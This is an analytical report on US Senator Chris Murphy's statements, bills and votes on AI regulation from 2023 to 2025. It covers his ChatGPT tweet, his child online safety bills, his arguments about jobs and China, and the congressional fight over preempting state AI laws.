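# Chris Murphy on AI regulation: statements, bills and votes, 2023 to 2025

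## Murphy's first statements on AI, 2023 and 2024

Chris Murphy is a Democrat and the junior US senator from Connecticut. He entered the Senate in 2013, weeks after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in his state, and was known for most of the next decade for his work on gun control. Several AI researchers publicly corrected his first widely read statement on artificial intelligence, a tweet from March 2023. Over the next two years, his main work on technology concerned loneliness and children's use of social media, and he mostly discussed AI as the next stage of the same problems. By August 2025, TIME (2025) was calling him "a key voice on an issue few in Congress speak out about" in a profile for its list of influential people in AI.

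In 2023 and 2024 Murphy sat on the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP), which covers schools, workplaces and public health, and therefore many of the places where people encounter AI. He also sat on Appropriations, which sets agency budgets, and on Foreign Relations. He was not on Commerce or Judiciary, the committees that handle most bills about technology companies. A HELP subcommittee held a hearing in September 2024 on preparing workers for AI. Murphy was not a member of that subcommittee, and *Reading the Room* (2025), the HELP Committee's printed record of the hearing, does not list him among the senators present.

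A bill's sponsor introduces it. Cosponsors add their names in support but may not have written any of it, though in speeches and press releases they often say they "introduced" it too. Under federal preemption, federal law overrides state law, so states can no longer make or enforce their own rules on a subject. This matters for everything Murphy did on AI from 2025 on. Employers were already pressing for something similar at the September 2024 hearing, where Ken Meyer, a witness for the Society for Human Resource Management, complained of a "confusing patchwork" of state and local AI rules and asked for "a uniform Federal standard". Whether such a standard would override state rules depends on how Congress writes it.

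When Murphy began to speak about AI, Congress had passed no general law on it, and many members said they were still learning what it was. In May 2023 The New Republic's *Congress Is Racing to Catch Up With Artificial Intelligence* quoted Senator Mark Warner, chair of the Intelligence Committee: "I think we're all trying to get educated as quickly as we can." The White House had issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the year before, but it was not binding, and some agencies ignored it. The New England Council's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Pending Before the 118th Congress* (2023) included a bill to keep autonomous AI from launching nuclear weapons. Broader efforts included Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's AI forums and a framework from Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Under that framework, as summarized in IDDP's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining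 to Generative AI* (2023), an independent body would have licensed the most sophisticated models. The VCU Wilder School, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, counts more than 150 AI bills in the two chambers in 2023 and 2024, none of which became law.

### The chemistry tweet

On March 26, 2023, Murphy told his roughly one million Twitter followers that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released four months earlier, had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had programmed it to do this, and that it "decided to teach itself" and then made the knowledge available to anyone who asked. He ended with the warning, "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

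A source close to the matter told The Daily Beast that Murphy was drawing on a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of social media. The group had posted the talk, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), two days before the tweet. In it, Harris and Raskin call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. They argue that a fairly simple system that picks the next video, trained only to keep people scrolling, was enough to produce addiction, polarization and other harms. They call systems like ChatGPT, which make content instead of picking it, the "second contact", and want rules in place before these systems also become too entangled with daily life to regulate. They also stress that large models show "emergent" abilities, which their makers did not deliberately put in.

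Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Murphy that his description was "dangerously misinformed" and that every sentence of it was incorrect. She later explained in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023) that no agent inside the chatbot decides anything. She also said it is wrong to claim that chemistry "wasn't built into the model", because OpenAI built a statistical model of an enormous body of text, a lot of it about chemistry. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, responded to Murphy's sentence about sharing knowledge. She told Gizmodo (2023) that ChatGPT answers the public's questions, on chemistry or anything else, "because OpenAI put that kind of interface on it".

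"Every sentence" is a little too strong. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the rules of chemistry into the program, and developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it after training. That part of the tweet has a defensible reading, and it is roughly what Harris and Raskin meant by emergence. But Murphy was less careful than they were. He described the machine as deciding, while Harris had told his audience that he was not saying the models were "agentic" or had minds and goals of their own.

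Some of the critics' claims have also dated. Bender told Gizmodo that such systems mimic human communication and do not understand language, "much less reason". By the end of 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University were using a system based on GPT-4 to plan and run reactions in an automated laboratory, and by 2026 AI systems were proving open conjectures in mathematics and making real contributions to scientific discovery. The tweet was still wrong, because it was about how ChatGPT had acquired its knowledge of chemistry as of early 2023, and Mitchell was right about that.

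Murphy responded within hours, and ungraciously, writing that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech". He said he knew that AI does not learn as a human does and had been using shorthand. He accused his critics of trying to bully policymakers away from regulating new technology by mocking them for not using the industry's words. His concern, he said, was that handing so many human functions over to AI could be disastrous and that the country was not having a working conversation about it. He said he had not meant AI "going rogue and destroying humanity". Harris and Raskin had likewise set aside what they called the AGI apocalypse. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system able to do most of the mental work that people do, and Murphy would later use the term for what the companies are racing to build.

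This was a political claim, and the corrections about chemistry did not refute it. Mitchell found the charge of bullying strange because many of the people who had corrected Murphy, including her, wanted the kind of transparency and accountability from technology companies that he was pushing for. Bender told The Daily Beast that "we desperately need smart regulation" of data collection, automated decisions and synthetic text. Nobody in the exchange argued that Congress was ready. Meredith Broussard of New York University, the kindest of the experts Gizmodo asked, described the affair as a lawmaker "learning in public" and saw nothing wrong with making mistakes along the way.

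The wording also affected who seemed responsible. Saying that ChatGPT decided to learn chemistry and share it leaves it unclear whom a legislator should hold to account, while the answer is fairly obvious if OpenAI is described as choosing the training text, training the model and opening it to the public. Bender told Gizmodo that OpenAI would like to say it is not accountable when ChatGPT puts out something false, and that "our government could say otherwise". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, worried that excitement about what the machines might become distracts people from the "small handful of firms" on which the current wave of AI depends. A senator who wants to regulate companies has good reason to describe them as the ones acting, as Murphy did in his next long piece on technology.

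### Loneliness, children and the algorithm bill

By then he had been writing about loneliness for some months. His 2022 essay on its politics in The Bulwark, a conservative news site, brought him more positive feedback in Connecticut than anything he had written on foreign policy, guns or health care. That response shook him into rethinking his approach as a lawmaker, according to *'I care about it'*, a Politico profile (Schumaker, 2023). He attributed loneliness to much more than technology. Americans, he argued, work longer hours, have fewer friends and little time for the ones they have, and live in towns whose shops and clubs have closed. In July 2023 he introduced the National Strategy for Social Connection Act with Tina Smith, a Democrat from Minnesota. It would have set up a White House office and an advisory council on social connection, with $5 million for research. Technology was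 one part of the bill's national strategy, alongside public health and the places where people gather.

His social media bill, the Protecting Kids on Social Media Act of April 2023, was much tougher. It would have banned children under 13 from the platforms, required age checks and parental consent for teenagers, and stopped companies from using the data they collect on minors to choose what to show them. Murphy wrote that he had introduced it with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and the Republicans Katie Britt and Tom Cotton, though Schatz was formally the sponsor and Murphy a cosponsor.

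The last of those provisions, the ban on personalized recommendations, is the one that bears on AI. When Murphy described the bill to a group of Connecticut high school students a week after its introduction, the ban alarmed them more than anything else in it. He wrote about their reaction in an essay for The New York Times, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted. In *Big Tech algorithms are killing kids' sense of discovery*, Murphy (2023) argued that looking for a song, a hobby or a friend has value apart from what one finds. He wrote that people learn what they like by exploring, that effort makes the result more satisfying, and that a feed that supplies everything takes the exploring away. Such a feed also makes many teenagers unhappy, he wrote, because companies know that content that stirs up bad feelings holds attention for longer.

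Murphy then turned to adults. He called social media "a preview of what is coming" with AI, whose psychological effect would make that of social media "look like child's play". He said machines that now help people find a song would soon write it. He predicted a "spiritual loss" as people handed over one human task after another, and he wanted a public conversation about whether this would make anyone happier. The argument expands on his replies to Mitchell, without mentioning chemistry. It is also close to Harris and Raskin's account of two contacts with AI, in which the first is a warning about the second.

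Techdirt, a technology news site hostile to the bill, replied in *Techno Moral Panics Are Making Senators Desperately Ridiculous* that there was no evidence for the claims in Murphy's essay. It compared the essay to earlier scares over television and Dungeons & Dragons, and mocked Murphy's nostalgia for waiting by the radio for a favorite song. It argued that a listener who depends on a disc jockey discovers very little, while a teenager with a streaming service can try any genre in a minute, and that children use the internet to learn everything from history to Rubik's cubes.

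Murphy did cite evidence on mental health, so Techdirt's "none" is unfair to that part of the essay. He cited a surgeon general's advisory that found "ample indicators" that social media can do profound harm to the young, and a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that a new TikTok user could encounter content about suicide within three minutes. He also noted that teenage sadness and suicide rose as algorithmic feeds spread, though that correlation could have other causes. Techdirt has the stronger argument on the essay's main claim, about discovery, because nothing Murphy cited shows that recommendations make children less curious. He based that claim on one 90-minute conversation and an intuition that many parents share. The passage on AI is a forecast, which was nearly unavoidable in July 2023.

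Murphy was surer about what government should do. In *Senator Chris Murphy on loneliness and social media regulation*, a March interview for Harvard Public Health magazine, Fitzgerald (2024) asked whether the companies might regulate themselves. Murphy said that "will not work", and that they cared only about profit and "addicting our kids". He said it was time for government to step in with "a pretty heavy hand". He also blamed Congress for choosing to leave social media alone, and argued that the country should have treated it like prescription drugs, which he said it regulated "very quickly" once it saw the danger. In fact, Congress did not require makers to show that a new drug was safe until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people, and did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. This history suggests that Congress tends to act after people have died,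 which arguably helps his case for moving early on AI.

Murphy also predicted in that interview that Congress would vote on protecting children online within twelve months. The Senate did so in July 2024, when it passed a package built around a rival bill from Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn. The House never took up the package, and Murphy's own bill did not become law.

### What he signed, and where the argument went

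His record on AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress looks thin. The two technology measures he promoted in these years, the social media bill and the loneliness bill, set no rules for AI developers, although the limit on recommendation algorithms would have reached one common use of machine learning. LegiPlex's *Christopher Murphy 2023-2024 Regular Session*, a commercial list of his legislation, lists him as primary sponsor of the Social Connection Act. In a sample of 60 entries from that list, no title mentions AI; the entries cover subjects such as plastic pellets, medical debt, judge shopping and a ZIP code for Scotland, Connecticut. But Senator Chris Murphy's office (2024) counted nearly 370 measures that he introduced or cosponsored in 2024 alone, 68 of them as lead sponsor, so he may well have added his name to an AI bill outside the sample.

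Murphy's work on loneliness mattered more to his later position than any bill of the period, because it gave him a reason to object to a chatbot even when it works as its maker intends. Most of the complaints that researchers made in 2023 were about false answers, bias and secrecy about training data. Murphy's objection applied to programs that work well. If friendship is good partly because it takes effort and involves another person, then a program does harm when it succeeds in offering the feeling of friendship on demand. A recommendation feed had only stood between a teenager and other people's songs and videos, whereas an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, replaces the other person.

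Senator Chris Murphy repeatedly described the use of AI as outsourcing. In his March 2023 reply to the researchers, he wrote that people were "outsourcing" human functions to AI, and in his July essay he wrote that they were about to outsource countless more. At a later HELP hearing on AI in schools, he spoke as the father of two teenagers and said that children "have outsourced friendship". His office reported the hearing under the title *AI Use in Classrooms Needs a Lot More Scrutiny*.

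Techdirt's objection also applies to chatbots, since a lonely teenager may turn to one because friends are already missing, and taking it away does not bring them back. Murphy had answered in 2023 that separating young people from the feed would push them into "real exploration to find connection", but this was a hope he had not tested. He nevertheless backed a stricter remedy for chatbots. The 2023 bill would have let teenagers stay on social media with their parents' consent and without the personalized feed. The GUARD Act of October 2025, which Murphy cosponsored, would ban AI companions for minors outright, according to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal & Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*.

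## His 2025 case for federal rules

In March 2025 Murphy went to Silicon Valley. Three months later, when he published the essay that drew on the trip, an aide told Axios that he had met leading AI companies, venture capitalists, whistleblowers and academics there. The aide said the companies and investors all told Murphy that everything is worth it to win against China, and that he was skeptical.

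On June 16, Sen. Chris Murphy published an essay on his Substack, which his office announced under the headline "Unregulated AI Will Destroy Our Economy and Culture". Murphy accused the industry of a "fraud" on the public and on "pliant, gullible" politicians for claiming that regulating AI means losing to China. He argued that China regulates AI and still competes. He also argued that the companies care only about profit, that their executives neither understand nor control what they have built, and that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, with the new ones going abroad.

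### Profit and control

Murphy wrote that Google, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic were racing one another to release "job-killing AGI", and that any talk of ethical AI was "whitewash". He said he had watched leaders like Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, support regulation on visits to the Capitol and then drop that support once Donald Trump was back in office. Altman's Senate testimony supports Murphy's account. In May 2023 Altman asked a subcommittee for an agency to license powerful models, and in May 2025 he told another Senate panel that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

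The claim that profit is the industry's *only* guide is harder to defend. Eleven days before the essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an op-ed against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind that state's AI safety law, also made an exception for Anthropic when he complained that "industry (not Anthropic)" was still pushing to block state rules. A company can back regulation because it expects to gain from it, but if profit explains both supporting and opposing a rule, a legislator learns very little from that explanation. Apple is also a strange company to list, since the usual complaint about it in 2025 was that it had barely begun to compete in AI.

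Murphy could have argued for federal rules without the claim about motives. Even a well-intentioned company has a reason to hurry if it expects a rival to release first, and a rule that binds every company removes that reason.

He also wrote that every executive he met had admitted to building a machine "they could not understand or control". He named none of them, and the meetings were private, so nobody can check whether they all said this. The claim that developers do not understand their systems would surprise few researchers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told senators in 2023 that the internal principles of large language models are unknown, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn how little developers understand their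 own systems.

Murphy's claim about "control" is stronger. A company decides what to train, whom to sell it to and when to withdraw it, but it cannot guarantee what the model will do in every situation. Russell warned about control of future AGI, while Murphy's sentence suggests that executives had already lost control of products they were selling. It is true that companies sell systems whose behavior they cannot fully predict, and this weaker claim is reason enough for outside testing.

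### Half of entry-level jobs

In June Murphy called the coming job losses "massive and devastating" and said this was "just common sense". In a September talk at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he said AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Murphy Addresses AI's Potential Impact on Jobs and Social Connection* (2025), an automated summary of his office's press release.

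The number comes from Amodei, who warned in an interview in late May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all such jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within five years. Murphy was borrowing a forecast from someone who builds the technology and whose company's ethical talk he had dismissed. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei has since shied away from specific predictions about the scale of the losses and writes instead of "unusually painful" disruption.

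The evidence so far is mixed. Fore (2025) reported in November, citing the Federal Reserve, that unemployment among recent graduates had reached 9.3%, the highest since 2014 outside the pandemic. That fits Murphy's fear, but it also fits an ordinary hiring slump. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. But when researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings looked at the whole labor market that October, they found no discernible disruption since the release of ChatGPT. Both findings can be true, because young programmers and customer service agents are a small part of the workforce.

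Molly Kinder, who worked on the Yale study, and her colleague Darrell West had appeared at the same Brookings event as Murphy two days before the study came out. West said on CNN in November that AI was already causing job losses, especially in routine and administrative work, according to a transcript on InsidePolitics. In early 2026 Altman accused companies of "AI-washing" layoffs, or using AI as a scapegoat. Brookings (2026) called assessments of AI's effects on employment to date "neither uniform nor conclusive". There are signs of early harm to entry-level workers in a few occupations, but nothing yet close to a loss of half of entry-level jobs.

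Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, made the case against Murphy's forecast in a statement for Schumer's AI forums. Over five decades Americans adopted the personal computer, the internet, the smartphone and factory robots, and unemployment showed no upward trend. Strain expected generative AI to be disruptive but not to leave people permanently without work. Whether that history is a good guide depends on what AI companies build. Personal computers took over some tasks and left people others to move into, but AGI, by definition, could do most of the new mental work too. Murphy accepted the companies' claim that AGI was coming. That was a bigger assumption in June 2025 than it is at the end of 2026, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

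Murphy gave little support for his claim that the new jobs will go abroad, beyond saying that other industries behave this way. The claim has some basis, because AI companies have used contractors in Kenya and the Philippines to label data and screen what models produce. But it fits poorly with his main fear, which is that companies will need very few workers. In that case, they would have less reason to look for cheap labor abroad.

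### The race with China

The industry and the Trump administration have a serious answer to Murphy. They argue that whoever builds AGI first may gain a permanent strategic advantage, a view that Graylin describes and disputes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. If that is right and the American lead is short, a few months could decide the outcome. American rules slow down only American companies, and China gives up nothing in return. The stakes also go well beyond sales. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In an article that disputes the race, Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that moving too slowly on military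 AI is riskier than "imperfect alignment" between people and machines. Someone who accepts these premises has good reason to oppose regulation.

Murphy accepted much of this. He wrote that America should want the jobs and political power that come with dominating AI, and that American standards should prevail over Chinese ones. But he disagreed that rules get in the way. He wrote that critics of regulation wrongly assume China will put no constraints on its own models.

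Murphy was right that China had rules. By 2023 its regulators had issued binding ones on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services for the public. The Chinese company DeepSeek was subject to those rules when it built the model that startled American investors in January 2025. But the rules differ considerably from what Murphy wanted. Many are about political control, such as the requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values". They exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, and they do not try to limit job losses, although Murphy later suggested that Beijing was handling job losses more thoughtfully than Washington.

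Murphy's claim that China was "actively building towards" a national AI law was out of date. China's cabinet, the State Council, had listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. It dropped the draft from its 2025 plan, published a month before Murphy's essay, and promised only to advance legislation on AI's "healthy development". But China has continued to regulate AI piece by piece. A requirement to label AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and in December regulators published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities.

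DeepSeek's success shows that a country can have AI rules and still produce a strong model. It does not show how much the rules held DeepSeek back, if at all, because nobody knows how it would have done without them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concludes that the effect of safety rules on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". But that conclusion is about rules meant to prevent hostile superintelligence. Murphy wanted government to "control for the job loss", and it is hard to see how a rule could do that without slowing the use of AI across the economy, which would probably set the country back far more than safety testing would. Slower adoption could also affect the race, since Graylin counts wide deployment among China's strengths.

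Murphy's last argument was that America could reach AGI first and lose anyway, "because we destroy ourselves along the race route". The argument holds only if his forecast about jobs is roughly right. If Strain is right instead, Murphy has shown that a country can tolerate some regulation, which justifies modest rules but not the alarm in his headline.

### Paris, TIME and Brookings

Within days, Murphy took the argument to Europe in a speech at the Paris Institute of Political Studies. He also visited Romania on the trip. Agerpres' *U.S. Senator Chris Murphy in Bucharest in bid to strengthen bilateral relationship* (2025) puts him in Bucharest on Saturday, June 21, so he spoke in Paris within a few days of that date.

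Murphy was answering a speech Vance gave in the same city on February 11, at an international AI summit. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, reported Vance's warning that too much regulation could cripple a growing industry. Vance also said the administration refused to see AI as a purely disruptive technology that would inevitably automate away the workforce. Murphy replied that "this is exactly what unregulated, unchecked AI will do", according to Sen. Chris Murphy's office, in *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*. Vance argued that AI would make workers more productive and better paid, and Murphy's office quoted no reply from Murphy to that argument.

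Murphy went too far when he called the administration "fully captured by the AI industry". A month earlier, Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them. But the law puts no duties on AI developers as such, so Murphy's complaint is fair if it is about them. He was more positive about the technology in Paris than in most of his statements, and predicted faster medical advances, cheaper production and more efficient administration.

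In August, Murphy told TIME that the threat to jobs would be "good politics for whichever party takes more seriously" the danger, and that Democrats had to choose whether to seize the opportunity. Axios had already mentioned his possible presidential ambitions. Murphy was judging companies by their motives, so readers may reasonably consider his own, though none of this makes his argument wrong.

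At the September 29 Brookings event, which was about purpose, Murphy connected jobs to his earlier work on loneliness. Acronym's *EOD* reported that he warned of "spiritual atrophy" and "political disintegration" if the job market changed drastically. He said advanced AI would leave people with even less time for friends, and that people like Altman are "fundamentally disconnected from reality". The newsletter's author thought Murphy was more worried about people withdrawing from one another than about work. If Murphy is right, sending checks to people who lose their jobs would solve only part of the problem.

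### The cyberattack and LeCun's reply

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a hacking campaign in which the attackers used Anthropic's own model to do most of the work. It published the details in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely responsible, and said the targets included technology companies, banks and government agencies. "Guys wake the f up," Murphy wrote on social media. He said AI would "destroy us" sooner than people think unless the country made regulating it a priority "tomorrow", Common Dreams reported.

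Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded by accusing companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare politicians into rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. A licensing system, for example, might only inconvenience Anthropic but force a small group that gives its model away to shut down. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar charge against the company. LeCun had been saying this for years, and had earlier accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture, as Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* reported.

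Some security researchers also doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get such obedient work out of models that frustrated everyone else. By late 2026, AI systems were breaking into hardened test networks without human help, which undermined his doubt about what AI can do but does not prove that Anthropic described this campaign accurately.

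Murphy was an unlikely mouthpiece for Anthropic, since in June he had named it among the companies whose ethics he considered whitewash. But a politician can dislike a company and still give it the rules it wants. Twice in 2025 he believed Anthropic's frightening statements, first about jobs and then about hacking, while he dismissed its reassurances about ethics. This makes sense if frightening statements hurt the company that makes them. LeCun argued that they can help it, and he may be right, since a warning about a powerful product also advertises it. Meta had its own interests here, as it had built much of its AI strategy on open models.

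Murphy's post named no rule, let alone one that favored Anthropic, which weakens LeCun's charge. Anthropic could also detect the attackers and cut them off because they were using a model that it runs itself. No company could have done so if the attackers had downloaded an open model, which is a problem for LeCun.

### The rules he named

Murphy was vague about remedies throughout 2025. His office's long release on the June essay quoted him calling for "guardrails" and "government policy and intervention" but included no specific rule from him. In Paris he wanted Europe and America to protect themselves together, and at Brookings he urged countries to agree on rules. An essay can reasonably argue for the principle first, but he also claimed that regulation would not make America lose the AI race, and nobody can judge that claim without knowing which regulation he meant.

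Murphy argued that government should regulate AI at the outset, as it had other life-changing technologies such as railroads and the internet, but these precedents did little to support his case. Congress first regulated the railroads in 1887, more than half a century after the first American lines opened, and it deliberately left most of the internet alone in the 1990s. A year before making this argument, Murphy himself had blamed Congress for doing nothing about social media.

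He was more specific at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, where he suggested starting with "very easy steps": watermarking AI-generated content and keeping children away from chatbots. He had already moved toward the second by cosponsoring the GUARD Act. His office quoted him in *Murphy In Munich On AI* as saying that such rules would not give "advantage to one company or another". This nearly answers LeCun, but people who run an open model on their own computers can often switch the watermark off. In Munich Murphy also worried that a "handful of companies" would control the technology. LeCun has the same fear, and his remedy is to keep models open.

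At a HELP Committee hearing on AI in classrooms, also in 2026, Murphy raised a third idea, but only as a question to a witness, Erin Mote. He noted that teachers need a license and asked whether experts should approve AI tools before teachers get them, to make sure the tools are designed mainly to support teaching and not to increase usage. Mote did not endorse an approval process. According to a transcript from Murphy's office, she described a benchmark that her group was developing with Arizona State University to measure how AI tools affect learning, and praised states that test the tools themselves. She also said that students gained about 10 percentage points when AI supported the person teaching them, compared with about 4.5 when that person worked alone. Murphy was more interested in the companies' motives, and said their software might steer teachers toward buying more of their products.

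His main fear was still that AI would eliminate jobs too quickly. In Munich he said that victory in the short run would mean not losing jobs "at a pace that creates political disintegration", but neither watermarks nor a ban on chatbots for children would slow those losses.

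## The fight over state AI laws, from May 2025

While Murphy was calling for federal rules on AI, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. In 2025 they tried to do this through a budget bill, a defense bill, and then a presidential order. The proposals in Congress became known as the AI moratorium.

### The ten-year ban and Connecticut's SB 2

On May 13, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The ban was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by one vote later that month. States could still have passed AI laws, but they would have had little reason to, because they couldn't have enforced them until 2035.

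Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the ban and listed the state laws it threatened in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Colorado would soon require developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and California would require them to disclose what data they train on. The ban threatened less in Connecticut, which had no general AI law. But Connecticut's privacy law lets people opt out of profiling, the automated evaluation of things like their health or finances, and Cantwell expected the ban to block that right when AI does the profiling.

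On May 14, a day after the House committee acted, the Connecticut Senate voted 32–4 for SB 2, a bill by the Democratic state senator James Maroney. It would have made companies disclose their use of AI, paid for training workers to use it, and made it a crime to share intimate images without consent. Craven (2025), in *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*, reported that supporters had first removed the most controversial sections. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, still feared that the bill would damage the state's technology sector. He threatened a veto, and the state House never took the bill up, according to CT Mirror (2025). A similar bill had died there the year before. Legislators did make deepfake revenge porn a crime and fund AI education.

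Lamont stopped SB 2 without federal involvement. Maroney could try again the next year, but a federal ban would have made a new law useless. He overstated one part of his case. In June he said the federal proposal would strip states of the ability to "combat deepfake revenge porn" (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Maroney Responds to Trump’s Push to Ban State Level AI Regulation*, 2025). By Cantwell's reading, the moratorium exempted criminal penalties, so Connecticut could have kept its new criminal offense, but victims in states that let them sue would have lost that right.

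### Broadband money and the 99–1 vote

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that gets a bill past the filibuster with a simple majority but allows only budget matters, so they could not copy the House ban directly. On June 5 the Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, instead made the ban a condition of funding. According to Reason, a state that regulated AI during the next ten years could lose its share of $500 million in new money from a federal broadband program.

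Pluribus News reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what reconciliation allows, asked the committee to make clear that only the new $500 million was at stake, not the program's full $42.5 billion. A determined governor could turn down an even share of the new money, about $10 million a state, but few could turn down their share of the whole program.

Cruz then negotiated a softer version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. The new text (Congressional Record, 2025) cut the ten years to five. It also spared laws on subjects such as child online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if they were "generally applicable" and put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A state law written specifically for chatbots could easily have failed the first test, and a company could have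 gone to court over the second.

Blackburn backed out within hours of the vote. Cruz blamed "outside interests" and named China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and left-wing groups. He did not mention the majority of Republican governors, who had signed a letter against the moratorium, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

Blackburn and Cantwell then moved to strike the whole section. The Senate agreed 99–1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Murphy voted to strike, as did Cruz, who had just told his colleagues that his deal would have "passed easily" a few hours earlier. The roll call is therefore poor evidence that 99 senators objected to a moratorium, and it is little evidence of Murphy's own view. At noon the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Murphy and every other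 Democrat opposed (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025).

There is no known statement by Murphy from these months on the House or Senate version. He was speaking and writing about AI in June, so he may well have mentioned it, but his vote is the only firm evidence of his position at the time.

### The defense bill

Preemption came up again in November. House Republican leaders were considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill that Congress almost always passes, and Trump endorsed the idea the next day (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*).

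Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate. On November 20, Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote to their Democratic colleagues, including Murphy, asking them to oppose any defense bill that included the moratorium. Only Markey and Warren signed the letter (Markey and Warren, 2025).

According to WSHU's *CT leaders oppose provision to ban state AI regulation* (2025), Murphy said in an Instagram video that a ban on state AI laws would be wildly unpopular and would benefit only AI companies. He said the provision was "written by the AI industry" and would keep people from lobbying their state legislature for a law under which "AI chatbots can’t cheerlead your kids into suicide".

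Murphy chose his example well, since hardly anyone will defend such a chatbot. But WSHU's report includes no evidence that the industry wrote the provision, and the industry was divided. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly opposed the ten-year version in June. Murphy also described the effect imprecisely. Under the House text from May, people could have lobbied for the law and the legislature could have passed it, but the state could not have enforced it.

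Maroney and more than 200 other state lawmakers also opposed the provision. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general who wrote to Congress against it. In December the leaders left the provision out of the final bill, so Murphy never had to vote on it.

### Trump's order and the GUARDRAILS Act

On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to publish a list of laws the administration objects to, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband grants from states with such laws.

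A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. Its main argument rests on the dormant commerce clause. Because the Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, courts have held that states may not unduly burden that trade even when Congress has done nothing. Jed Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) that the argument mainly requires a state to have favored its own companies over out-of-state ones. He found it "difficult" to see that purpose in laws about safety, consumer protection or bias. A weakness of the funding threat is that Congress controls federal spending, and five months earlier the Senate had voted to remove a very similar condition on broadband money.

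Lawyers and advocates disagreed about whether the order spared child safety laws. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025) told clients in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* that the order would not invalidate them. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said Trump had broken a promise to exempt them. Both had a point, because Trump exempted child safety laws from the federal legislation he asked his advisers to draft, but not from the order's sections on lawsuits and funding.

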